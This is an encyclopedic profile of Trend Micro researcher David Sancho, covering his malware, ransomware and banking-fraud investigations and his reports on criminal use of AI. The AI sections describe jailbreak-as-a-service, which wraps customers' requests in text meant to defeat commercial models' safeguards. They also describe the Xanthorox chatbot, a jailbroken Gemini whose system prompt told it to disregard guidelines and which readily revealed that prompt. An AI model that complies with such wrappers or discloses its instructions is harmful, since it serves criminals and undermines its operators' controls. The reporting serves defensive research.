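# David Sancho, threat researcher at Trend Micro: career and work

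## Who is David Sancho, and what is known of his career?

David Sancho is a senior threat researcher at Trend Micro, a cybersecurity company. He joined in 2002 and has spent his documented career there. He has studied computer worms, ransomware (malicious software that locks a computer or its data until the victim pays), attacks on online banking, and the markets where criminals trade with one another. Since 2023 he has also written a series of reports, most of them with his colleague Vincenzo Ciancaglini, on how criminals use generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Many of those reports deal with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write prose and computer code on request.

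Nearly everything public about Sancho's career comes from short biographies on conference and magazine websites and from the bylines of his own articles. Speakers or their employers usually supply such biographies, so they are good evidence of job titles and joining dates but weaker evidence of how well someone does the job.

### Trend Micro, TrendAI and the FTR team

Trend Micro (2018) described itself as a seller of security products to consumers, businesses and governments, with nearly 6,000 employees in more than 50 countries. On 23 March 2026, Trend Micro (2026) announced that its enterprise cybersecurity business would operate as TrendAI. The company had already used the name a month earlier in a press release about software licences, *TrendAI™ Flex Delivers Flexibility, Scalability and Control to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

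The company kept its name. In the Australian version of the announcement, Trend Micro (2026) describes TrendAI as a business unit of its parent, Trend Micro Incorporated. By August, the menu above a Japanese article on the year's threats, Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), listed TrendAI beside four sister businesses: TrendLife for families, Magna for AI infrastructure, VicOne for connected cars and TXOne Networks for industrial systems. Sancho's research now appears on the TrendAI website, and the company has applied the new brand retroactively. His article from December 2018, published more than seven years before the announcement, lists "TrendAI Research" as a co-author.

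A threat researcher studies attackers, their tools and their markets, usually for a security company or a government. Researchers take apart samples of malware to learn what it does and how to detect it. Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take control of a computer. Researchers also study the criminal underground, the forums, chat channels and shops where criminals trade tools, data and services. This work is closer to market research than to engineering, because it involves reading advertisements, comparing prices and following arguments between sellers and customers.

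At Trend Micro this work belongs largely to the Forward-Looking Threat Research (FTR) team, which studies cybercrime and emerging threats. *Federico Maggi*, a 2018 speaker page from the security conference Black Hat, describes the team as fighting cybercriminals and trying to predict how cybercrime will develop. Robert McArdle, a director of the team, specialised in future threats and open-source intelligence (gathering information from public sources), according to his biography at USENIX, an association for computing professionals. He also coordinated investigations with police forces in several countries. According to MIT Technology Review's *Vincenzo Ciancaglini*, Ciancaglini's duties on the team include analysing underground forums and the darknet, the part of the internet reached only through special software.

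The fullest account of how the team works is a 2025 Techzine interview, *Trend Micro keeps an eye on today’s and tomorrow’s threats*. Feike Hacquebord, the principal threat researcher whom the interview describes as leading the forward-looking team, says the team never pays criminals and does not hack them. Its researchers watch criminal circles, analyse internet traffic, and work with outside organisations that are legally allowed to go deeper into the dark web than Trend Micro does. They also benefit from quarrels among criminals. Trend Micro learned that the ransomware gang Black Basta regarded it as a formidable opponent only because somebody leaked the gang's chat logs.

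These rules matter when reading Sancho's later reports. A team that does not buy from criminals can read sellers' promises and customers' comments far more easily than it can test the goods.

The team looks less far ahead than the name "forward-looking" suggests. Hacquebord told Techzine that the next six months are easier to predict than the next five years, and that some attacks are already under way in one industry or region before they spread to others. The team's job is to notice these attacks early and warn everyone else. It exchanges findings with Trend Micro's incident response staff, who help customers during and after a break-in. Its research also helps to sell the company. Rense Buijen, head of incident response, says it helps set Trend Micro apart from some 3,500 competing vendors.

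### From anti-virus engineer to threat researcher

Little is on record about Sancho before 2002. He held "a variety of technical security-related roles" before joining Trend Micro, according to RSA Conference's *David Sancho*, an undated speaker biography. No biography or interview found so far names an earlier employer or a degree, or explains how he entered the field. More is public about some of his colleagues. MIT Technology Review lists two master's degrees for Ciancaglini, several years as a developer at a travel technology firm in France, and a doctorate on peer-to-peer networks. Maggi taught at the Politecnico di Milano as an assistant professor before he joined Trend Micro.

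The earliest job title found for Sancho dates from 2005. The American trade magazine eWeek called him a "senior anti-virus research engineer" in an article about his white paper on bot worms, malware that spreads by itself and gives an attacker remote control of each infected computer. The article refers to the recent Zotob worm, which broke out in August 2005. Three years after joining Trend Micro, he already held a senior post and spoke to the press about his own research.

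Two later job titles are undated. InfoconDB's *David Sancho*, an entry in an archive of conference talks, lists him as "Senior Anti-Malware Researcher". DefCamp's *David Sancho*, from a security conference in Romania, lists him as "Senior Malware Researcher" and places him at Trend Micro's Spanish branch. It is unclear which title came first, and both may loosely describe the same job.

Dated pages from the following years describe his work but don't give his job title. In November 2014 Virus Bulletin wrote in its *Botconf 2014 preview* (2014) that he had spoken at a number of the magazine's conferences and seminars "a few years ago". That December he presented an investigation of banking fraud at Botconf, a conference in France on fighting botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. He was on the forward-looking team by 20 February 2018, when SecureWorld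 (2018), a security news site, quoted "David Sancho of the FTR Team" on the future of digital extortion, but he may have joined well before then.

Cyber Magazine's *David Sancho* (2025) listed him as Senior Threat Researcher in March 2025, the earliest firm date for his current title. He probably held it earlier, since RSA Conference and other organisers use it on undated pages.

No source explains why his titles changed. Every one of them contains the word "senior", so the changes don't show that he was promoted. They reflect the industry's changing vocabulary at least as much as his own progress. Companies that had sold "anti-virus" in the early 2000s later spoke of "malware", and then of "threats", which covers the criminals as well as their programs. His subjects widened in the same direction. The 2005 paper was about how worms spread and how to block them. By 2018 he was writing about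 extortion as a business, including how criminals might set a ransom according to what the victim can afford to lose.

The biographies also allow a rough estimate of when he started in security. RSA Conference credits him with more than 27 years in the field. That text was written no later than 2026, so if the figure is right, he started by 1999, or by 1997 if the text dates from 2024. InfoconDB has an older, nearly identical version that gives more than 12 years. That would date the older version to around 2009 to 2011, which fits the job title in it, a step between anti-virus engineer in 2005 and threat researcher in 2025.

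If Sancho started in the late 1990s, he would have spent between three and five years in the unnamed jobs before Trend Micro. This is an estimate because "more than" sets only a minimum, conference organisers reuse old biographies for years without correcting the numbers, and nobody has said what counts as his first year "in the security field". A third profile, Infosecurity Magazine's *David Sancho*, describes over 20 years spent investigating and disrupting cybercrime, which is compatible with the other figures but too vague to narrow them.

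### Skills and duties

His DefCamp biography gives the most detailed description of his work. It lists a technical background in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without having its source code. An analyst runs the program in an isolated environment, or translates it back into low-level instructions and reads those, to learn which files it changes, which servers it contacts and what it steals. The biography also lists some low-level programming and Perl scripting, both commonly used in that work. At DefCamp he spoke about steganography, the hiding of data inside other data, and how malware authors use it to conceal settings and further malicious code in images and network traffic.

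Sancho also investigates cases and has "contacts in law enforcement agencies in Southern Europe", according to the DefCamp text. Cyber Magazine repeats the phrase in 2025, but its profile reuses DefCamp's wording and so adds no independent support. Trend Micro's record does make the claim believable. *The Spanish Police dismantle an international band*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports that the company's threat investigators took part in a 2017 case against a group that developed and sold malware online. Europol coordinated the case, Spanish and British police units worked on it, and officers arrested three people in Spain and two in the United Kingdom. INCIBE names none of the company's researchers, so whether Sancho was involved is unknown.

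Sancho's remaining duties are speaking to audiences, the press and customers. DefCamp's text describes him as a good speaker, at ease with the media, who has addressed audiences "from the very technical to the more sales-oriented ones". This praise probably comes from Sancho or his employer, but he has spoken at conferences in several countries, and the trade press has quoted him since at least 2005. According to RSA Conference, he has also presented at customer events, on business issues as well as malware. Talking to customers is a normal part of such a job, and is one reason company researchers' reports tend to end with advice to buyers of security products.

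Infosecurity Magazine says he leads research that turns intelligence about malware into defences for companies. This probably means that he leads individual projects rather than the FTR team, since other sources name McArdle and Hacquebord as the team's leaders.

### His present role and the TrendAI author page

The best evidence of what Sancho does now is his author page, TrendAI's *David Sancho*. On 26 November 2026 it listed 22 articles. The newest, written with Salvatore Gariuolo and Ciancaglini and published eight days earlier, sets out principles behind criminals' adoption of AI. Six of the articles are from 2026, so he is clearly still an active researcher at the company. The page gives no job title, but nothing suggests that his title has changed since March 2025.

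The six articles also show how broad the job is. Three are about AI, including the November piece and two February experiments with Numaan Huq on how fast an attacker can build a tailored scam from public photographs or a LinkedIn profile. The others cover the theft of login details, the market for corrupt company insiders, and changes in the ransomware business. Of the 22 articles on the full list, nine are about AI, all from August 2023 or later. Ciancaglini is a co-author on at least eight of the 22, and Mayra Rosario Fuentes, who often writes with Sancho about criminal markets, is a co-author on five. Sancho is listed first on twelve, but this is weak evidence that he led the work, because several of the bylines are alphabetical by first name.

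The page lists only part of his work. It begins in December 2018, sixteen years after he joined Trend Micro, so it leaves out the 2005 bot worm paper, the 2014 banking investigation and the early 2018 report on digital extortion, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trend Micro: Beware Digital Extortion Attacks This Year* attributes to him. It also omits at least one report from 2026. The page has no entries between September 2019 and June 2022, but because the list is incomplete, it is unclear whether he paused publishing or the website is missing reports from that period.

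The total also varies by date and language. The German version of the page at TrendAI had three articles in May 2026. The English version had 19 on 12 October, the oldest from June 2019. Six weeks later it had 22. The additions were two articles he had published in between and the one from December 2018.

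## What has he investigated in cybercrime apart from AI?

Sancho moved gradually from studying malware to studying the criminals behind it. His best-documented work between 2005 and 2014 was on individual attacks, but he was already following payments and sales commissions in 2012.

### Bot worms

ITBusiness.ca also published the white paper that brought Sancho into the trade press in 2005, as an article under his name titled *The Future of Bot Worms*. He wrote that authors were by then building all bot worms from modules. One module might break in through a software flaw, another might send infected emails, and a third might spread the worm over file-sharing networks. The author chose the modules that suited the aim of stealing information and keeping control of the computer.

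Modules also made worms quicker to produce. Once somebody had published an exploit (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw), a worm's author could attach it to an old worm, recompile it and release it. Sancho listed the time between a flaw's publication and its use by five well-known worms: 366 days for Nimda, 185 for Slammer, 26 for Blaster, 18 for Sasser and 4 for Zotob. These five don't give an average for all worms, but a company that needed a week to test and install an update would have been safe from Sasser and exposed to Zotob. Sancho told home users to install Microsoft's updates immediately, and companies to add systems that recognise and block a worm's network traffic.

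His boldest forecast was about RSS, which lets a program on the user's computer automatically collect new items from chosen websites. A worm could add a malicious site to the program's list, or replace an existing one, and the program would then download malware by itself. Personal firewalls would allow the download because the user had already approved the program. The downloads would continue even after anti-virus software removed the worm, because the altered list would remain.

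Sancho considered the attack "not highly dangerous right now". RSS programs followed no common standard, so an attacker would have to write for a specific one. He thought this might change with Internet Explorer 7, which was to have RSS built in. eWeek left out his assessment of the current danger and reported a warning that such hijacking would become commonplace once the browser shipped. No source found so far shows that worms took up the technique. There is more support for his broader forecast that web traffic would become a popular route for malware, since the ransomware he studied in 2012 spread through websites.

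He was more doubtful about worms that rewrite their exploit code for every attack to escape detectors that match a fixed pattern. A worm's author would have to understand the exploit well enough to vary it, which takes time, and would probably have to choose between a fast attack and a stealthy one. Worm authors could already evade detection more easily by compressing the same program with a different algorithm and sending it out again whenever an anti-virus company learned to detect it.

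His DefCamp talk, *When Steganography Stops Being Cool*, was also about concealment. He argued that more and more criminals were using steganography and that the security industry needed better ways to detect it.

### The police Trojan

In *The “Police Trojan”*, Sancho and Hacquebord (2012) examined ransomware that impersonated the police. When the program first ran, it contacted the attackers' server, which identified the victim's country. The attackers targeted Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Belgium, Great Britain and Austria. If the victim was anywhere else, the server sent a command that made the program delete itself. Otherwise, it sent a picture with the local police force's logo, which the program displayed across the whole screen. The notice accused the victim of illegal activity and demanded a fine. To pay, the victim had to buy a prepaid voucher from Ukash or Paysafecard and enter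 its code.

While the notice was on the screen, the program kept closing Windows tools that a knowledgeable user might use to remove it. It also closed accessibility tools such as Narrator, which reads the screen aloud. An administrator can get back into the computer by renaming the Windows command prompt to pass for one of these tools and opening it with a key combination. The program also rejected obviously invented voucher codes, such as any containing "12345". The authors thought little of the programming because some of the checks contradicted one another and the program failed when they gave it a file with a valid code.

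The gang was better at organisation. Each copy of the malware carried a user name, such as "affiliate_18", and sent it to the server with the voucher code, presumably so the operators knew which partner had earned a commission. Sancho and Hacquebord thought most of these partners ran pornographic websites. Visitors to such sites were more likely to believe an accusation of illegal viewing, and to pay. The two researchers had not confirmed the whole path of infection, though, and knew that other kinds of sites also spread the malware.

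They began tracing the gang from a single server in Ukraine. It had hosted five web domains connected with the police forces that the Trojan imitated, and four of them were registered with the same email address. That address led to domains from campaigns in 2010 and 2011 that had spread the data-stealing programs ZeuS and Carberp, a hard-to-detect program called TDSS, and fake anti-virus software. They then looked for other domains that shared a server or registrant with these, and found a Russian reseller of "bulletproof" hosting, which tolerates criminal customers. The reseller advertised servers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Ukraine, the four countries where the Trojan's servers were located.

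The TDSS samples were the same files that Rove Digital, an Estonian gang, had distributed through its partners until the FBI and the Estonian police, with help from Trend Micro and others, shut it down in November 2011. Sancho and Hacquebord wrote that they "suspect" some of the police Trojan gang had once been Rove Digital's partners, but they named nobody. The connection is plausible but unproven, since one person may register domains for several gangs and several gangs may distribute the same malware.

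Later that year Sancho (2012), in *Police Ransomware Update*, reported that many new groups were making their own versions. He guessed that police ransomware was replacing fake anti-virus software, which was fooling fewer people. He admitted that he was judging by how often Trend Micro detected each type, which doesn't show how much money either made. When one of the servers could not determine a victim's location, it displayed a fake security alert instead of a police notice, so he thought the same developers were behind both. He had also found at least two suspected partner programmes but had not managed to sign up for them, so he had no steady supply of samples.

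The follow-up is most useful for its account of how the criminals turned vouchers into cash. Nobody records a voucher changing hands until someone spends it, so the money is very hard to trace. The criminals sold their vouchers to underground exchanges for 40 to 50% of face value, and the exchanges resold them to bargain hunters for about 90%. A €100 fine therefore brought the gang €40 to €50, before it paid its partner. The voucher companies responded by getting public exchanges taken down and by cancelling vouchers that showed suspicious patterns, such as repeated balance checks.

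In February 2013 Spain announced that it had broken up a police ransomware gang. Spanish police arrested six Russians, two Ukrainians and two Georgians, according to Clendenning's Associated Press report *Spain busts 'ransomware' cybercrime gang* (2013). The alleged founder, a 27-year-old Russian, was already in custody in the United Arab Emirates, where he had gone on holiday. Infosecurity Magazine's *Reveton ransomware gang busted by Europol* reports that he was arrested in Dubai and describes the ten people held in Spain as the gang's money launderers.

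The officials' figures are hard to reconcile. They said the gang demanded €100, made at least €1 million a year, and got money from fewer than 3% of the people whose computers it infected. If all the income had come from fines, the gang would have needed 10,000 payments a year and more than 330,000 infected computers, but Europol spoke of tens of thousands. Money the gang took from victims' bank accounts through cash machines may explain part of the difference.

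Rik Ferguson, then Trend Micro's vice president of security research, attributed the arrests to close cooperation between "Trend Micro threat research" and Spanish police. Neither report names Sancho or Hacquebord or identifies the gang as the one they had traced. Ferguson told Infosecurity Magazine that other criminals were still using the malware.

### Operation Emmental

Two years after the police Trojan papers, Sancho, Hacquebord and Rainer Link described an attack on online banking in *Finding Holes*. They called it Operation Emmental, after the Swiss cheese. The title page lists all three as members of the Forward-Looking Threat Research Team, so Sancho had joined it by 2014. He presented the investigation at Botconf that December as *Finding Holes in Banking 2FA*. 2FA, or two-factor authentication, requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

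Many banks used a one-time code sent by text message as the second proof. A thief who had stolen a password from someone's computer would still not have that person's phone. The Emmental gang got round this by tricking customers into compromising both devices.

The attack began with an email in the customer's own language, apparently from a well-known company. Anyone who opened the attachment and clicked past a warning installed a fake Windows update, which changed two settings and then deleted itself. One change affected DNS, the system computers use to find the server behind a web address. The computer now used the attackers' DNS server, so a customer who typed the bank's correct address reached a copy of its website. The other change added a false security certificate, which stopped the browser from warning that the copy was not genuine. A later anti-virus scan would find no malware, because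 only the altered settings remained.

The copied site asked for the customer's login details and PIN, then for a code that the bank was supposedly sending by text. When no text came, the site offered an Android app with the bank's logo and colours. The app displayed a number from a preset list, the customer typed it in, and the site showed a message that the new security feature was working. The whole procedure was a pretext for getting the app onto the phone, where it intercepted the bank's real text messages and forwarded the codes to the attackers, who could then log in as the customer.

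Sancho and his co-authors examined one of the attackers' DNS servers for a few days before it stopped working. It redirected visitors from 34 bank sites: 16 in Switzerland, seven in Sweden, six in Austria and five in Japan. The paper contains no estimate of how many customers lost money. Russian slang in the app's code suggested that the attackers included Russian speakers, and connection logs suggested a link to Romania, but the researchers could not tell whether the leaders lived there.

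The researchers warned the banks and recommended stronger checks, including card readers, multiple transaction codes and photoTAN, in which the customer scans a coloured pattern to get a code. Some of the banks already had such methods but kept them for premium customers or made them optional. The researchers suspected that this was because of cost and convenience.

### The business of cybercrime

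Around 2008, most criminals wrote their own tools or hired someone to do it. They could buy them by December 2018, when Sancho described the underground software business. Six months later, he, Numaan Huq, Vladimir Kropotov, Mayra Rosario Fuentes and others reported that sellers were offering ready-to-use malware for robbing cash machines and that some supplied instructions for the robbery, according to the summary at TrendAI.

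Criminals who buy and sell like companies may also be organised like them. In *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business* (2023), Sancho and Fuentes sorted criminal groups into three sizes and chose a well-documented case for each.

| Size | Staff and affiliates | Annual revenue | Management layers | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1–5 | Under $500,000 | 1 | Scan4You, which let criminals check whether anti-virus software detected their malware |
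| Medium | 6–49 | Up to $50 million | 2 | MaxiDed, a bulletproof hosting company |
| Large | 50 or more | $50 million or more | 3 | Conti, a ransomware gang |

The larger the criminal group, the more it resembled an ordinary employer. One of Scan4You's two operators had a day job as a software developer. Conti, whose internal chats leaked in 2022, had a human resources department, two offices and an employee-of-the-month bonus of half a month's salary. Its developers earned about $2,000 a month, roughly the going rate in Russia.

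The details about Conti are strong evidence because they come from the gang's own messages. The financial figures are weaker. Sancho and Fuentes built model accounts for each size of group and said that these were estimates. For Conti they used revenue of $180 million in 2021, although elsewhere in the paper the same sum covers about two years. Conti counts as large either way. Trend Micro's press release for the study, *Wages Dominate Cybercrime Groups' Operating Expenses* (2023), announced that a typical large group spends 80% of its operating expenses on wages. That figure is weak evidence of what is typical, because Conti is the only large group in the study with a set of accounts, and those accounts are a reconstruction.

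The comparison helps police work out which records to look for. A group with dozens of employees has to keep salary lists, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and perhaps an organisation chart. Sancho and Fuentes think that leaking such records can hurt a gang more than seizing its servers, because the gang can rent new servers but its members may never trust one another again.

Sancho has studied looser forms of organisation on his own. In 2022 he wrote about contests in which criminals crowdsource new ways to attack systems. In 2025 he wrote about hacktivists, who break into computers for political reasons, and found that their groups had become smaller but far more capable.

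Ransomware has changed more than any of his other early subjects. Gangs now break into company networks, encrypt the data and threaten to publish it. In *The Near and Far Future of Ransomware* (December 2022), Hacquebord, Hilt and Sancho expected gradual changes at first, such as more automation and more attacks on cloud services, according to Euro Security's *Latest research shows how cybercriminals’ business models may change*. They also made the more drastic prediction that gangs under pressure would find other ways to make money from a break-in, according to Trend Micro's *The Future of Ransomware*. For example, gangs might bet on a fall in a company's share price and then spread damaging information about it.

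In October 2026 Sancho, Asako Koizumi, Christopher Boyton, Joshua Paul Ignacio and others described something close to this as the current situation. According to TrendAI's summary, their main finding is that ransomware has become one of several ways to profit from a break-in, and that access to the victim's systems is now the main commodity.

That would make the 2022 forecast a good one, but Sancho helped write both reports. His colleague Robert McArdle also describes a slower change. In *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, Coker (2026) reports a speech McArdle gave in Dublin three weeks later. McArdle called recent ransomware "pretty stagnant and boring", and expected the sale of stolen data to seriously rival extortion only during 2027. He also expected bought access to lose value, because AI tools are making it easier for attackers to break in themselves.

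In *From Stealers to Systems* (April 2026), Boyton, Sancho and Matsukawa argue that stolen passwords are losing value. The paper covers infostealers, malware that copies login details from a victim's computer. More websites now accept passkeys, which rely on a secret key that stays on the user's device, so there is no password to steal. Criminals therefore increasingly want session tokens, the pieces of data that show a website that someone has already logged in. The paper supports this with a market analysis and criminals' own discussions, but gives no record of prices.

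They have better numbers on how the thieves organise. An operation called the CLR Team supplied partners with malware at no upfront charge and let them keep 85% of the proceeds. In six months it had more than 150 users and collected over 30,000 packages of stolen data. When police and Microsoft disrupted one of the infostealers it offered, the team replaced it with another. The researchers describe such partner programmes as a recent development among infostealers and found only a few. The police Trojan gang was using the same principle in 2012.

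Some criminals would rather pay an employee than steal a login. Fuentes, Stephen Hilt and Sancho watched this market for two years and published their findings in August 2026 as TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*. They drew on documented crimes and on advertisements in forums and the messaging service Telegram. Advertisements are good evidence of what criminals want and what they offer to pay, but they can't show how many employees accept.

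The main finding is that insiders are most valuable to criminals when they have the authority to approve something, which is worth more than access to a computer system alone. A courier employee who falsely marks a parcel as delivered can release a payment to a fraudulent seller. Phone company staff are among the best paid because they can transfer a customer's number to a criminal's SIM card. The criminal then receives the customer's text messages, including the login codes that the Emmental gang needed a fake app to intercept.

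## What has he reported about criminals' use of AI?

Since 2023 Sancho has studied criminals' use of AI much as he studied malware and stolen data, by looking at what sellers offer, what they charge and whether the goods work. His main conclusion, which has changed little, is that criminals use AI mostly by misusing legitimate companies' products, and that underground sellers exaggerate what they have.

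### The co-authors and the 2020 report

Vincenzo Ciancaglini co-wrote eight of the ten AI reports found under Sancho's name. He was a senior threat researcher at Trend Micro by May 2024, when MIT Technology Review interviewed him for *Five ways criminals are using AI*. He said that most criminals are "regular folks" who want to be productive, like anyone else. The reports likewise treat criminals as customers who decide whether a tool is worth its price.

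Salvatore Gariuolo has co-written three of the ten instalments in the series, starting in July 2025. Numaan Huq, who researched cash machine malware with Sancho in 2019, has co-written two. In June 2025, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini published a guide to agentic AI, systems that make decisions and carry out tasks by themselves. According to TrendAI's list of its articles, *AI and Emerging Technologies*, Huq, Gariuolo and Roel Reyes built a replica of an AI-powered scam operation in 2025 to show how little skill such fraud now requires.

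Trend Micro had already covered criminal AI in *Exploiting AI*, which it published in November 2020 with Europol, the European Union's police agency, and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute. TrendAI credits the three organisations and no individuals. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* (January 2026), Ciancaglini and Sancho attribute the work to the Forward-Looking Threat Research team, in collaboration with the two agencies. Sancho had belonged to that team since at least 2014, so he may have contributed, but these credits don't establish that he did. His author page doesn't list the report, but the page is incomplete, so the omission isn't evidence against his involvement.

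### What the researchers look at

Like the team's other work, the AI reports draw on criminals' advertisements, the services themselves and malware samples. An advertisement doesn't prove that the product exists. Using a service shows what it can do, but not how many people pay for it. A malware sample shows that somebody wrote the program, but that person could have been a criminal, a spy or a university researcher.

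The team also depends on other people's discoveries. For example, Google, other security companies and Ukraine's computer emergency response team first disclosed most of the AI malware in the January 2026 report.

### From WormGPT to jailbreak-as-a-service

In *Hype vs. Reality* (August 2023), Sancho and Ciancaglini asked whether generative AI had disrupted the criminal underground as it had the technology industry, and answered "No." Criminals were using ChatGPT, adding its features to their own products and trying to remove its restrictions. Maras (2026) cites the report in *AI crime*, an essay for UNICRI.

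The best-known criminal product of that summer was WormGPT, a chatbot that a Portuguese programmer had started in March. It went on public sale in June and disappeared from the market in early August. According to Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Realität*, the German version of the report, it cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and the seller would set up a private copy for €5,000. The seller presented it as a specially trained system, free of OpenAI's restrictions. Its author had built it on an open-source model, which anybody can download and modify.

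TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, the first update, reported that by May 2024 criminals seemed to have stopped training their own models and were jailbreaking existing ones instead. Jailbreaking means getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block. At the RSA Conference that month, Trend Micro said it had found only one criminal LLM, WormGPT, and a growing number of jailbreaking services, including EscapeGPT and BlackHatGPT, according to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024).

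The researchers call this business jailbreak-as-a-service. A customer types a question into the seller's chatbot, and the seller's software adds text meant to bypass a commercial model's safeguards and sends both to the model. The customer doesn't need to know any jailbreaks. Criminals are also wary of using ChatGPT directly because they fear OpenAI could trace them, but a customer who uses the seller's chatbot has to trust the seller instead.

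The second update, *Surging Hype*, followed in July 2024. Sancho and Ciancaglini found WormGPT on sale again, in three versions with no explanation of how they differed. They could not tell whether these continued the old project or had only borrowed its name. Another chatbot, DarkBERT, had also returned. Its seller had once advertised it with other, very similar chatbots in a single post that disappeared after a week, and the researchers suspected a scam.

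*Surging Hype* opens with a warning that criminal abuse of generative AI is developing at "a blazing pace", but concludes that demand for criminal LLMs was growing "slowly but steadily" and that the researchers had "yet to see actual criminal LLMs". This seems to conflict with the company's statement in May that WormGPT was a criminal LLM. The two statements may differ on how much of a model criminals must build before it counts as their own.

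In October 2024 Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote about elections, which they saw as an opportunity for fraudsters as well as for governments that want to damage a politician's reputation. When they returned to the wider market in January 2026, it had settled down, with fewer new brands and a handful of lasting sellers. Many more chatbots were using the WormGPT name, though probably none were connected with the original. The sellers of one claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure the researchers doubted. Another chatbot, KawaiiGPT, was free and relied on commercial models, including DeepSeek and Google's Gemini.

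Ciancaglini and Sancho attribute the lack of truly criminal models to cost. Training a competitive LLM takes computing power, data and expertise, and it is far cheaper to exploit a model that a legitimate company has already spent billions on. Criminals can also download free models without safeguards, but the researchers consider these weaker than the best commercial ones.

This explanation of the sellers' behavior is convincing. The same report's claim that criminal AI has moved "decisively from experimentation to industrialization" has less support, because the report includes no year-to-year counts of services, customers or losses.

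### Xanthorox

Xanthorox was a chatbot that seemed to contradict the researchers' account. Its developer announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. It cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. For $2,500 a year, customers also got custom model training, early access to new features and 24-hour support. The developer said it was for security research and ethical hacking, and promoted it openly on a website and a YouTube channel.

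Xanthorox's main selling point was that it supposedly ran its own models on its own servers, out of reach of companies such as OpenAI and Google. The press repeated this claim. Hackread's *Xanthorox AI Surfaces on Dark Web as Full Spectrum Hacking Assistant* described "fully custom-built language models" and live searches through more than 50 search engines.

In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* (November 2025), Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the Xanthorox chatbot by giving it the kinds of task a criminal might. They don't explain how they got access, and this omission matters because their colleague Hacquebord has said that the team never pays criminals.

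| What the developer or the press promised | What Sancho and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Custom-built models | A jailbroken commercial model, probably Google's Gemini Pro |
| Dedicated servers | Possibly a self-hosted website, but a model on Google's infrastructure |
| Internet search | An option that produced only an error message |
| Training on the latest data | No knowledge of fairly recent software flaws |
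| "Agentex", a version that turns a request into a finished malicious program | No direct test, only a demonstration video |

Xanthorox did best at programming. The researchers asked for two tools, one to run code stored in an encrypted file and one to disguise JavaScript, and judged both effective and easy to follow. Xanthorox had no stolen card numbers, but it would write code for sorting through stolen data.

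The researchers worked out what was behind the chatbot partly by questioning it. It readily output its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any conversation. Many of these told the model to disregard guidelines and moral limits, a jailbreak that an operator with a genuinely independent model would have had little need for. Others set up a flirtatious female persona, for which the researchers could see no criminal use. The extra training appeared to serve the same two purposes.

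The chatbot also identified itself as Gemini Pro. That is poor evidence by itself, because language models often give wrong answers about their own origins, and the researchers acknowledged that Xanthorox might use several models. Google provided much better evidence when it confirmed, after Sancho and colleagues sent it their findings, that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in violation of its rules. Google did not say which version, or whether other companies' models were involved.

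Dependence on Google would explain several of the chatbot's limitations. An operator who sends criminal requests to somebody else's model has to avoid attention, and visits to criminal websites would attract it. The operator also threatened to close the account of anyone who used Xanthorox to make phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal login details. The researchers therefore didn't test phishing, but they wrote, without giving evidence, that they knew the chatbot could make such sites.

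They called the product "somewhat underwhelming" but still useful to criminals, mainly for writing code. Its value depends on how reliably ordinary chatbots refuse the same requests. The study treats them as always refusing, which overstates their reliability. In January, Ciancaglini and Sancho themselves discussed an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed, in which the operators used its Claude models to develop malicious scripts. They thought the campaign showed what a well-funded group with suspected links to China could do, but that ordinary criminals had different needs and might not have the same skill.

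### Malware that requests code from an AI model

Malware authors, like other programmers, use chatbots to write code faster. A newer technique is to build malware that sends requests to an AI model after infecting a computer, then runs the code it receives, which can differ with every infection.

Ciancaglini and Sancho discuss five examples. The oldest, MalTerminal, probably dates from before November 2023, because it relies on a connection to OpenAI that the company deprecated that month. Another, LameHug, reached Ukrainian state agencies in 2025 and used a model on the AI platform Hugging Face to write code for finding and stealing files. Two of the others are weaker evidence of real crime. The security company ESET reported PromptLock as AI-powered ransomware, but it was a demonstration by researchers at New York University, and Google thought PROMPTFLUX was still in development.

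The two authors doubt that many criminals will adopt the technique, mainly because such malware needs an API key, a code that identifies a customer to the AI provider. Once the provider discovers the abuse, it can revoke the key, and every copy of the malware that uses that key stops receiving code. The attacker could keep supplying new keys, but the provider could then look for and block the requests themselves.

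An attacker could avoid the provider by putting the model on the victim's computer. PromptLock worked this way, but every infection required an 11-gigabyte download, which is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

Neither solution makes the results predictable. If an attacker sends the same request from 100 infected computers, some will receive working code, some will receive code that does something slightly different, and some will receive code that doesn't run. With conventional malware, the attacker can test one program and send it to every computer. The authors expect AI-generated code to be useful mainly in small, targeted attacks, or perhaps as an occasional extra in otherwise ordinary malware.

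The argument about predictability seems the most durable of the three, although better models would weaken it. A provider can revoke a key only after it notices a problem, and download size matters less if a smaller model is good enough. Sancho and his co-authors had already suggested in the Xanthorox study that criminals might one day run small models across many infected computers. Their forecast also leaves out the more common case, in which a criminal uses AI to write malware before releasing it.

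### Deepfakes and personal information

The researchers have been more worried about deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. The May 2024 update reported the first real deepfake services for criminals, some of which could defeat the identity checks used by financial companies. By July, Sancho and Ciancaglini had found advertisements for software that could replace a face during a live video call or make a talking figure from one photograph. They expected such tools to do more damage than chatbots. A few months earlier, fraudsters had used a deepfake video conference to trick a finance worker into sending them $25 million.

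They added "if their advertisements are to be believed", and much of what they knew about these tools came from sellers' descriptions and demonstrations. The article also recommends Trend Micro's own deepfake detector, so the company had a commercial interest in the warning.

In July 2025, Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini published a full report on criminals' use of deepfakes, *Deepfake It 'til You Make It*. It covers the tools, the market for them and how deepfakes fit into existing criminal businesses, according to TrendAI. Six months later, Ciancaglini and Sancho reported that prices had fallen so far that some services were free. Sellers on underground forums were providing tutorials and customer support for getting around banks' identity checks.

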